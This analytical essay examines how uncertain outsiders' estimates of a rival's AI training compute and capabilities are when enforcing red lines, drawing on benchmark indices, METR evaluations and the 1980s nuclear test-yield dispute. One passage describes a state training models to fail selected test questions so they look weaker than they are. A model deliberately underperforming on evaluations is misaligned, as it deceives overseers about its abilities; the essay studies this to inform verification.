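The estimate fell by a factor of four, although no input changed by more than a factor of about two. The number of parameters enters the calculation twice, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Reducing the parameters by less than a third therefore halves the operations, and halving the tokens per parameter halves them again. The revised figure is still a guess, and Nesov chose the new inputs to fit the disclosure. Nesov also noted that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having exceeded 10^26 operations.

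These overestimates concern a company in an open society, with investors, published prices and many outsiders who follow its work. Estimates of Chinese developers are not necessarily worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* noted in 2025 that among the leading developers of reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or use of compute. The bigger difference is that no foreign government can order a Chinese laboratory to hand over its records.

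The direction of the bias might also change. Chinese developers are short of chips and have a strong reason to train efficiently, so an analyst who infers compute from a model's abilities may overestimate it, as outsiders did with Anthropic. Estimates based on known data centers may be too low because they miss hidden sites or rented chips. An enforcer that lowered its estimates for China because of Anthropic's experience could make them less accurate.

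### Factors of uncertainty at a limit of 10^26

The accuracy of a developer's own estimate is a useful benchmark for an outsider's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute by tracking their chip use or by calculating the number of operations from the model's architecture. Either method is allowed a 30% margin of error, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, and developers must record their method. A developer that reports 10^26 operations may therefore have used anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26.

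The 30% is a legal tolerance, and developers with good logs can surely do better. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that robust audits could keep the error in a company's accounts of its compute to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. For an outsider with no logs or auditors, an error of 30%, or roughly a factor of 1.3, would be a good result.

For a hostile enforcer, the factor has to combine the errors in all the inputs. If they are independent and roughly lognormal, as in the model used earlier, the logarithms of the factors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

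ln k = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

Suppose State A has found B's data center and uses the hardware method.

| Input | Factor of uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the site | 2.3 | Cottier and Bye's interval for Horinger |
| Share of the chips used for this run | 1.5 | assumption |
| Length of the run | 1.3 | assumption |
| Utilization | 1.3 | Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50% |
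| Number format | 2 | 8-bit and 16-bit equally likely |
| All combined | 3.4 | |

The combined factor of 3.4 is close to the 3.7 that Epoch AI's margin implies for its best-supported figures. Because the formula squares each term, the largest errors account for most of the total. If A's spies learned exactly how long the run lasted and how well the chips performed, the factor would fall only to 3.2. Learning the site's exact computing power instead would lower it to 2.4, and learning the number format would lower it to 2.7.

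For a limit of 10^26 operations, these factors have the following consequences.

| Who makes the estimate | k | True size if the estimate is 10^26 | False alarm, run of 0.8 × 10^26 | Miss, run of 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, at the EU margin | 1.3 | 0.77 to 1.3 × 10^26 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Outsider who knows the number format | 2.7 | 0.37 to 2.7 × 10^26 | 33% | 9% |
| Outsider who does not | 3.4 | 0.29 to 3.4 × 10^26 | 36% | 13% |

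With a factor of 3.4, B has to keep a run below 0.29 × 10^26 operations to hold the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 40. A run above the red line has to reach 3.4 × 10^26 operations before A's chance of missing it falls to 1 in 40. The top of this range is more than eleven times the bottom, and for any run inside it, A's measurement error has more than a 1 in 40 chance of producing the wrong verdict.

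It is uncertain whether the most important runs will fall in that zone. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier of AI without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. If so, many of the most important runs could be close enough to the limit for an outsider to misjudge them. Nesov, by contrast, expects about 1.5 × 10^27 operations for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. An outsider could hardly mistake a run of that size for one within the limit.

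The factor of 3.4 also leaves out bias. Suppose B trains a model with 0.73 × 10^26 operations, Nesov's revised figure for Opus 4, and A's analysts estimate 3.0 × 10^26 because they make the assumptions behind Nesov's earlier guess. If they believe their factor of uncertainty is 2.7, they will report with 95% confidence that the run used between 1.1 and 8.2 × 10^26 operations, a range entirely above the limit, even though B complied.

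## Estimating a rival's capabilities from test scores

If a red line limits what a rival's AI can do, the enforcer can test the model directly, if it can get access, rather than go through the long process of inferring operations from chips. But testing has errors too. A benchmark score measures how a model did under one tester's conditions, while a government mainly wants to estimate what the model can do in general.

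### Chance errors in a single score

Suppose State A gives State B's newest model a test of 100 questions, and the model answers 50 correctly. Those 100 questions are a sample of all the similar ones A could have asked, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. If the model gets a share p of n questions right, the typical size of this chance error is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

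which here is 5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 questions it would run from 47% to 53%.

Models also answer the same question differently on different runs, because their output is partly random. Repeating the test averages out this variation but not the luck in the choice of questions. Suppose B's model always gets 40 of the questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. One run then has a margin of error of 9.8 points, and an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 8.8 points.

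### Errors that push a score one way

A score also depends on how hard the tester tried to draw out the model's ability. Testers decide how long the model may work on a problem, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they collected from outside sources generally came from different scaffolds (the software that runs a model and connects it to tools). A tester with a weaker scaffold than the developer's will consistently underestimate the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who loosely suggested that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

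Test questions that leak into the training data have the opposite effect. If B's model had seen 20 of A's 100 questions with their answers, it might get all of those right and half of the rest, and score 60% instead of 50%. Developers can also raise scores without a leak by publishing only their best results or optimizing their models for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to counter selective publication, but it says optimization can still lead it to overrate some models.

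Unlike a developer seeking customers, a state trying to stay under a red line wants its models to look weak, and it could train them to fail selected questions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example for a limit on perplexity. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch that trick but might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. A foreign enforcer could try the retraining only if it had the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

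Even a perfect test covers only the models that A can access. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If B also withholds its best models, testing its public ones gives A a lower bound on B's capability but doesn't show how far B exceeds it.

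Leaked questions make false alarms more likely, while weak testing, deliberate failure and hidden models make misses more likely. A has no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

An enforcer could reduce some of these errors by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

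expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An error in a test score matters less when the slope is steeper. On the benchmark ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), a model near 50% gains about 5 percentage points for each extra index point. On WeirdML (slope 0.08), it gains about 2. A's margin of 9.8 percentage points therefore corresponds to 1.9 index points on a test like ARC-AGI and 4.9 on a test like WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 index points a year, so 4.9 points is about four months of progress.

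In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index and its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by moving one model's capability until the overall fit worsened by 5%, which doesn't give a probability that the true value lies within the bars. The new Bayesian method estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together and gives each model a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change also allows direct comparisons between models. This is useful because some errors affect many models at once. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch AI thought, the estimate for every model tested on it should be higher, but the differences between those models may barely change.

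Epoch AI's figures from before the change give an idea of the uncertainty.

| Model | Developer | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI (US) | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

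Suppose the United States had set a red line at 158. Kimi K3's estimated score is just under that, but if the error follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-three chance that its true score is above the line. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out a week apart in July 2026, and Kimi K3's estimate is 3.7 points lower, or about three months of progress. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for that gap runs from almost nothing to six and a half months. An official who says China is "three months behind" and one who says it has nearly caught up could both cite these numbers.

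The intervals are also wider at the frontier, where an enforcer would probably set a limit. Claude Fable 5's interval is almost three times as wide as GPT-5.1's, partly because GPT-5.1 is close to one of the scale's two fixed points. It is also because few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is poorly known. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates that difficulty. Qwen3-Max is an exception to the pattern, and its interval extends 14 points above its estimate.

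Some of the uncertainty comes from choices the analysts make. Epoch AI's formula can approach a score of 100% but never reach it, so the new method records a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above. A model's other scores also affect its index, so the effect on the final figure should be smaller, but a change of only a point or two would move Kimi K3 across a limit of 158.

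In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 11.5 points above the earlier figure for Fable 5, and some of the rise may come from the index's new method. A limit written in index points would therefore have to name a version of the index.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, it was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours.

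Although METR could run both models as often as it liked, the top of the first interval is 11 times the bottom, and for the second the ratio is 16. The first interval is about as wide as the range an outsider gets when estimating a training run without knowing the number format. METR's intervals are wide mainly because the test had too few long tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the set, the results give a reasonable lower bound on its ability but almost no upper bound.

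An enforcer considering preventive action also wants to know when the rival will cross the limit, and the data are even weaker on that point. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results and found that four different growth curves fitted them equally well but led to very different forecasts. Under one curve, the 95% confidence interval for when the time horizon would reach 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033. Under another, it was July 2028 to March 2032.

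### Official tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance in AI.

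Epoch AI's figures also put DeepSeek behind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released that same week, scored 145.0 (interval 142.5 to 146.8), against 150 for GPT-5. That is a lag of about four months. DeepSeek had published its weights, so anyone who doubted the American results could repeat the tests.

Those conditions were unusually good for an official evaluation, but they still left room for suspicion. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls that restrict China's supply of AI chips, so it was grading a competitor it was trying to hold back. If the department announced that a secret Chinese model had crossed a red line by two index points, no outsider could rerun the test.

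### Why companies' loss figures are not comparable

Pretraining loss, the basis of Pachocki's proposed limits, has little random error when one company uses it to compare its own models. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of text that it took from its own codebase and held out of the training data. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figures come from Anthropic's code. The two companies therefore tested their models on different texts.

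Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so a single model might have a loss of 0.7 per token on one company's code and 0.9 on the other's. If the limit were 0.8 for both, with a lower loss meaning a more capable model, the same model would breach the limit on the first company's test and comply with it on the second's. The difference in how the companies split text into tokens adds a further discrepancy.

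In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan regards only the shapes of the two curves as comparable. Shapes can be informative. For example, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Comparing slopes between companies needs care, because the same improvement looks smaller per token for a company whose tokens are shorter. Percentage changes remove that problem, but every text contains some details that no model could predict, and the loss falls by a smaller percentage on a text that has more of them.

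Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text for all the leading companies. That would work for companies that cooperate, but a hostile state would have to run the test honestly on its own raw models, which outsiders usually cannot use, and keep the text out of its training data. Even if an enforcer learned a rival's loss, it could not convert that loss into test scores. Oaoage lists almost the same loss for GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

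### What METR could establish inside Anthropic

A case from autumn 2026 suggests how much uncertainty remains even when the developer cooperates. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw records of benchmark scores, training compute and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

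METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the figures behind that estimate:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
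| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

If a red line forbade progress at more than twice the old rate, the main estimate of 1.9 times would be just within it. If the error follows a bell curve that matches the width of the 95% interval, the chance that the true figure exceeded the limit is about 38% if the curve is centered on 1.9, and about 67% if it is centered on the middle of the interval, 2.15. Mowshowitz also points out that an observer who saw only the public models, and not the unreleased ones, could argue that progress had hardly changed pace, apart from one jump.

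Anthropic faced a similar problem with a limit of its own. In August it told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research closely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public "not yet" conveyed much more certainty than the evidence supported.

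Careless handling of data can add to such errors. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

*METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to take the conclusion largely on trust, and their reactions varied with their prior beliefs. Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly, while others moved much further toward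 expecting rapid progress.

An enforcer would sometimes have an easier question than METR did, because it is simpler to establish whether a model exceeds a fixed score than whether a company's progress has doubled in speed. If a spy stole the weights, the enforcer could run the test itself. Without the weights, State A would have to rely on intercepted messages, a few documents and perhaps one informant, and it could not ask B's engineers what the numbers meant. State A also could not publish as much as METR did. Anthropic allowed METR to describe the kinds of evidence it had withheld, but if A described its evidence in the same detail, B might identify the informant.

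## The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on the size of nuclear tests, which American scientists could estimate only from thousands of kilometers away. The limit came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on July 3, 1974. The treaty prohibited underground weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons (kt), about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The United States never threatened force over the limit, so it was a milder commitment than a red line, but the dispute is the best-documented case of a government alleging violations close to a limit when it could only estimate the quantity being limited.

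### The choice of 150 kilotons

The 150-kt limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150 kt, and raised the offer. American seismologists thought they could monitor any of these limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that took part in the later dispute, and the article is sympathetic to a complete ban on testing.

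The limit took effect at the end of March 1976, and both governments promised to observe it even though neither had ratified the treaty. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides had agreed to what people called the "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

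The treaty also required each country to tell the other the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. With those figures, American seismologists could have calibrated their estimates of all the other Soviet tests. The data might have reassured some senators who were reluctant to ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, but the exchange was due only after ratification.

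### Why Soviet tests looked too large

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound compresses air. Seismologists measure these waves at stations around the world and calculate a magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A / T) + C

A is the height of the wave in nanometers, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the station. They average the results from many stations and then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this one for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

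log₁₀(yield in kt) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2. For that magnitude, the formula gives a base-10 logarithm of the yield of 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80. This corresponds to about 630 kt, more than four times the limit.

That result would be right only if the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan had the same geology as Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The rock beneath Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits them well. So an explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield. Doubling the height of the waves raises the magnitude by 0.3 and the estimated yield by a factor of 2.4.

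American scientists had seen the effect on one of their own explosions. In 1965 the United States detonated LONGSHOT, an 80-kt device, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits P waves well. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt. In Evernden and Marsh's version of the formula, that error corresponds to 0.46 magnitude units.

The remedy is to subtract a correction from the magnitude of each Soviet test before converting it to a yield. The table shows how different corrections change the estimated yield of a magnitude 6.2 test.

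| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Estimated yield | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kt | US government before 1977 |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 kt | US government from 1977 |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kt | Some outside seismologists |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 kt | Evernden and Marsh, for Kazakhstan |
| 0.50 | 5.70 | 150 kt | Nobody; the value that would put the test at the limit |

Each tenth of a unit in the correction changes the yield estimate by a third. The seismic record is the same in every row, so the dispute over whether the Soviet Union had cheated became one over how large the correction should be.

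### The 1977 correction

As soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the center's estimates needed a correction for geology. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

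This choice reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false alarms more likely. If the right correction for Kazakhstan was 0.45, a correction of 0.20 made every estimate about double the true yield. A Soviet test at exactly 150 kt would have been estimated at 308 kt, and any test above 73 kt would have looked like a violation.

Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh, a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, complained that the government had "decreed by bureaucratic fiat" a correction of 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. Part of their evidence came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula applied to P waves gave yields three to four times larger than the Rayleigh waves did. A correction of 0.38 to 0.48 removes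 that gap. A separate method, based on how long P waves took to reach a station near the Soviet site, gave 0.45.

Evernden and Marsh also compared seismic estimates with the CIA's estimates of Soviet warhead yields. Without using seismic data, the CIA had put the yields of several new Soviet missile warheads at 300 to 600 kt. With a correction of 0.2, the seismic estimates for five large tests at the Soviet Union's Arctic site before 1976 were 600 to 800 kt, a range in which the Soviet Union had no known warheads. With a correction of 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kt. This check assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full power, and it concerns a different site, but it does not depend on a theory of the rock.

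*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, treated the same 1977 decision as a cover-up. It said the Carter White House had ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a method that cut their estimates in half, to avoid confronting Moscow. Tests that had appeared to be around 300 kt were then "corrected" and declared legal. A reduction of 0.2 units lowers an estimate by 44%, or nearly half, so Heritage was attacking the same figure as Evernden and Marsh. Heritage thought the government had chosen it to hide violations, while Evernden and Marsh thought it was too small and made tests within the limit look like violations.

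Heritage had the weaker scientific case. It called any correction for geology "at best an educated guess", but LONGSHOT had shown a large error on an explosion whose size the United States knew, and later scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to increase the correction. The White House's motive is harder to determine. Scientists recommended the correction for good reasons, but the White House could also have welcomed it as a way to avoid a quarrel with Moscow. Outsiders could not check the official calculation because the government classified the constants in its formula.

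### The case that the Soviets cheated

Heritage also made an argument that did not depend on the correction. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through much the same rock, so any geological error affects both and cancels out when analysts compare them. Heritage said the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the early tests were at 150 kt, the later ones were at about 300 kt. If the later ones were at 150 kt, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at no more than half of what the treaty allowed, which Heritage found incredible.

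Evernden and Marsh's figures make the increase look bigger. They report that the maximum magnitude was 5.8 just after the limit took effect and later rose to 6.2, which corresponds to a 3.2-fold increase in yield. With their correction of 0.45, the largest early tests were only about 55 kt. People who believed the Soviet Union had complied therefore had to explain why its early tests were so far below the limit.

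The Office of Technology Assessment reported two possible explanations. One was that the pattern was not new, since yields at the Kazakh site had followed a similar course in the two years before the treaty. The other was that the Soviet Union had decided to move its high-yield tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. The second fits the record well, because all the large Soviet tests before 1976 took place in the Arctic. Both countries could also test at high yields until the limit took effect, and American officials assumed that the Soviets, like the United States, had used that time to finish testing their next generation of warheads. All this makes low yields in 1976 and 1977 much less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the Soviets complied.

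Heritage counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 with readings substantially above 150 kt. These were weaker evidence than 15 independent readings would have been, because they all relied on the same correction. Heritage conceded that nobody could prove a violation "in a purely scientific manner", and rested its conclusion on its broader view of the Soviet government. It listed alleged breaches of other arms treaties and argued that new Soviet missiles gave Moscow a strong reason to test above the limit.

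Ronald Reagan's administration turned this suspicion into an official finding. In a March 1987 report to Congress, it said that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty, a charge similar to those it had made for years. William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee in June 1988 that the "totality of evidence" had strengthened the finding. When the committee asked for the reasoning, Burns answered that the United States wanted to be able to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely" that the Soviets are in violation, he said. As van der Vink and Paine point out, this treats uncertainty about compliance as evidence of a breach. By that reasoning, less accurate instruments would strengthen the case against the Soviet Union.

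The British government was more cautious. In May 1986 Baroness Young, a Foreign Office minister, said in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1986) that yield estimates were uncertain but that some Soviet tests gave "legitimate causes of concern". Britain had urged the Soviet Union to resolve that concern. Expressing concern requires much less evidence than finding that a violation is likely.

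### What the record of tests showed

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the whole series of Soviet tests instead of the highest readings. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kt. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. If a country held its tests at exactly 150 kt, about half of them would appear to exceed the limit.

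The total of 200 makes the Soviet record look better than it should, because most of the tests were far too small to come near the limit. It is more useful to compare the number of estimates above the limit with the number of tests close to 150 kt. About twenty tests at exactly 150 kt would produce ten estimates above the limit. Some of those estimates could be far too high. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union conducted twenty tests at 150 kt, and the United States measured them with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, there was a 92% chance that at least one would appear to be 225 kt or more.

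The American tests served as a check on the method. The US government could establish the yields of its own explosions to within about 10% by analyzing radioactive samples, and it said it had kept to the limit. If seismic estimates still showed about ten apparent American violations, a similar number of Soviet ones was weak evidence of cheating. The comparison does not check the geological correction, though, because tests in Nevada do not need one.

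The Office of Technology Assessment cited calculations by Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues. Using a correction of 0.35 and P waves alone, Sykes's group estimated that the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 had yields of 140 to 176 kt, with an average of 153 kt. The average was 150 kt when they added surface waves where they could. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also studied the statistics and concluded that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kt. Livermore's conclusion is more persuasive because the laboratory had no professional interest in clearing the way for tighter restrictions on testing.

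Those who thought the Soviets had complied still disagreed about the numbers. Even with their larger correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the largest tests in Kazakhstan at about 175 kt on average, with a range of 155 to 195 kt. With a correction of 0.35, their formula would have given over 230 kt, while Sykes's group found about 150 kt using the same correction, so the difference must come from the magnitudes or the formula. Evernden and Marsh did not think the extra 25 kt meant cheating. They argued that a 175 kt test offered no technical advantage over a 150 kt test, and expected some detail of the seismology to explain the excess. That expectation was reasonable, but it was also a judgment about Soviet motives, much like the opposite one Heritage had made.

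Other critics went further. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, a 1988 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that the accusations "were known to be false when first made". It came from the Geological Survey in Menlo Park, California, where Evernden worked, so it may not be an independent opinion. Although its title alleges lies, its summary says only that Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz and former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had misled the public "either by design or as the result of being misinformed". Research published before the treaty had shown that Soviet tests would look larger than they were, so the government could have known that its estimates were doubtful, but this does not establish what Reagan knew.

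The administration's handling of criticism gave its opponents more reason to suspect bad faith. Its witnesses told Congress that the Office of Technology Assessment's study was "flawed", but offered no technical evidence, even after the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for some. In a foreword to the published hearing, the chairman rebuked them for making unsubstantiated charges. The White House also rejected a congressional proposal for 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, although Moscow seemed willing to accept them. Meanwhile, a Defense Department official complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from there.

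### Measuring on the test site

Reagan wanted to replace estimates from distant seismometers with measurements taken next to the explosion by an American system called CORRTEX. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten meters from the one that held the nuclear device and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the device exploded, the shock wave spread through the rock and crushed the cable. Instruments at the surface recorded how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for larger explosions.

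*Test ban compliance*, a news article in *Science*, described remote seismic methods as too inaccurate to verify compliance effectively, which was the case for CORRTEX. The administration claimed a factor of uncertainty of 1.3 for CORRTEX at Soviet sites, compared with 2 for seismology. In 1974 the US government had accepted a factor of 2 as adequate, at a lower confidence level than the 95% now in use. By 1987 the administration regarded 1.3 as the standard. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought the administration had chosen this number simply because the new system could achieve it.

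CORRTEX had its own sources of error. For a test near the limit, a one-meter error in the distance between the cable and the center of the explosion changes the yield estimate by about 50 kt. Analysts also have to choose which few milliseconds of the recording to use. For an American test with a known yield of 62 kt, one interval gave an average estimate of 110 kt, and a narrower one gave 60 kt. Analysts base this choice on experience with similar rock, but American scientists had little experience with Soviet rock.

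The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could match the factor of 1.3 if the two countries calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. CORRTEX could measure those yields and would not then be needed at every test. Opponents of CORRTEX suspected that its supporters liked it because it could not help police a complete ban, since a country testing in secret would not invite foreigners to lay a cable. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior arms control post at the Defense Department, confirmed in 1988 that some officials regarded these limitations "as virtues". Heritage, however, had called for an on-site cable in 1984 because it did not trust yields supplied by Moscow, and an independent measurement did answer that objection, whatever other aims its supporters had.

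The two countries broke their impasse over verification after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In 1987 specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* reports that the two sides decided to let each country's experts test the other's methods on real explosions. Reagan and Gorbachev approved this at their Washington summit that December, and the first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

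Soviet scientists came to watch the American explosion, which CORRTEX measured at about 155 to 163 kt, above the 150-kt limit. The State Department said the test conformed to the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said its yield was "clearly below" the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". It added that Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kt.

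The equipment had worked properly. With a factor of uncertainty of 1.3, an explosion of 140 kt has about a 30% chance of appearing to exceed 150 kt. American officials immediately allowed for this uncertainty in their own test, and were justified in doing so because they had other information about its yield. They had been much less willing to allow for it in Soviet tests, for which they had no such information.

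The second explosion took place at the Soviet site on September 14. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kt from distant seismic signals, using formulas worked out beforehand. Their estimate was very close to the on-site measurements, and they took this as support for earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied. Their stated uncertainty was a factor of about 1.6 at 95% confidence, or a range of roughly 70 to 180 kt, so one explosion could not confirm those findings. Still, an error of 0.2 in the geological correction would have thrown a P-wave estimate off by a factor of 1.8, and no error of that size appeared.

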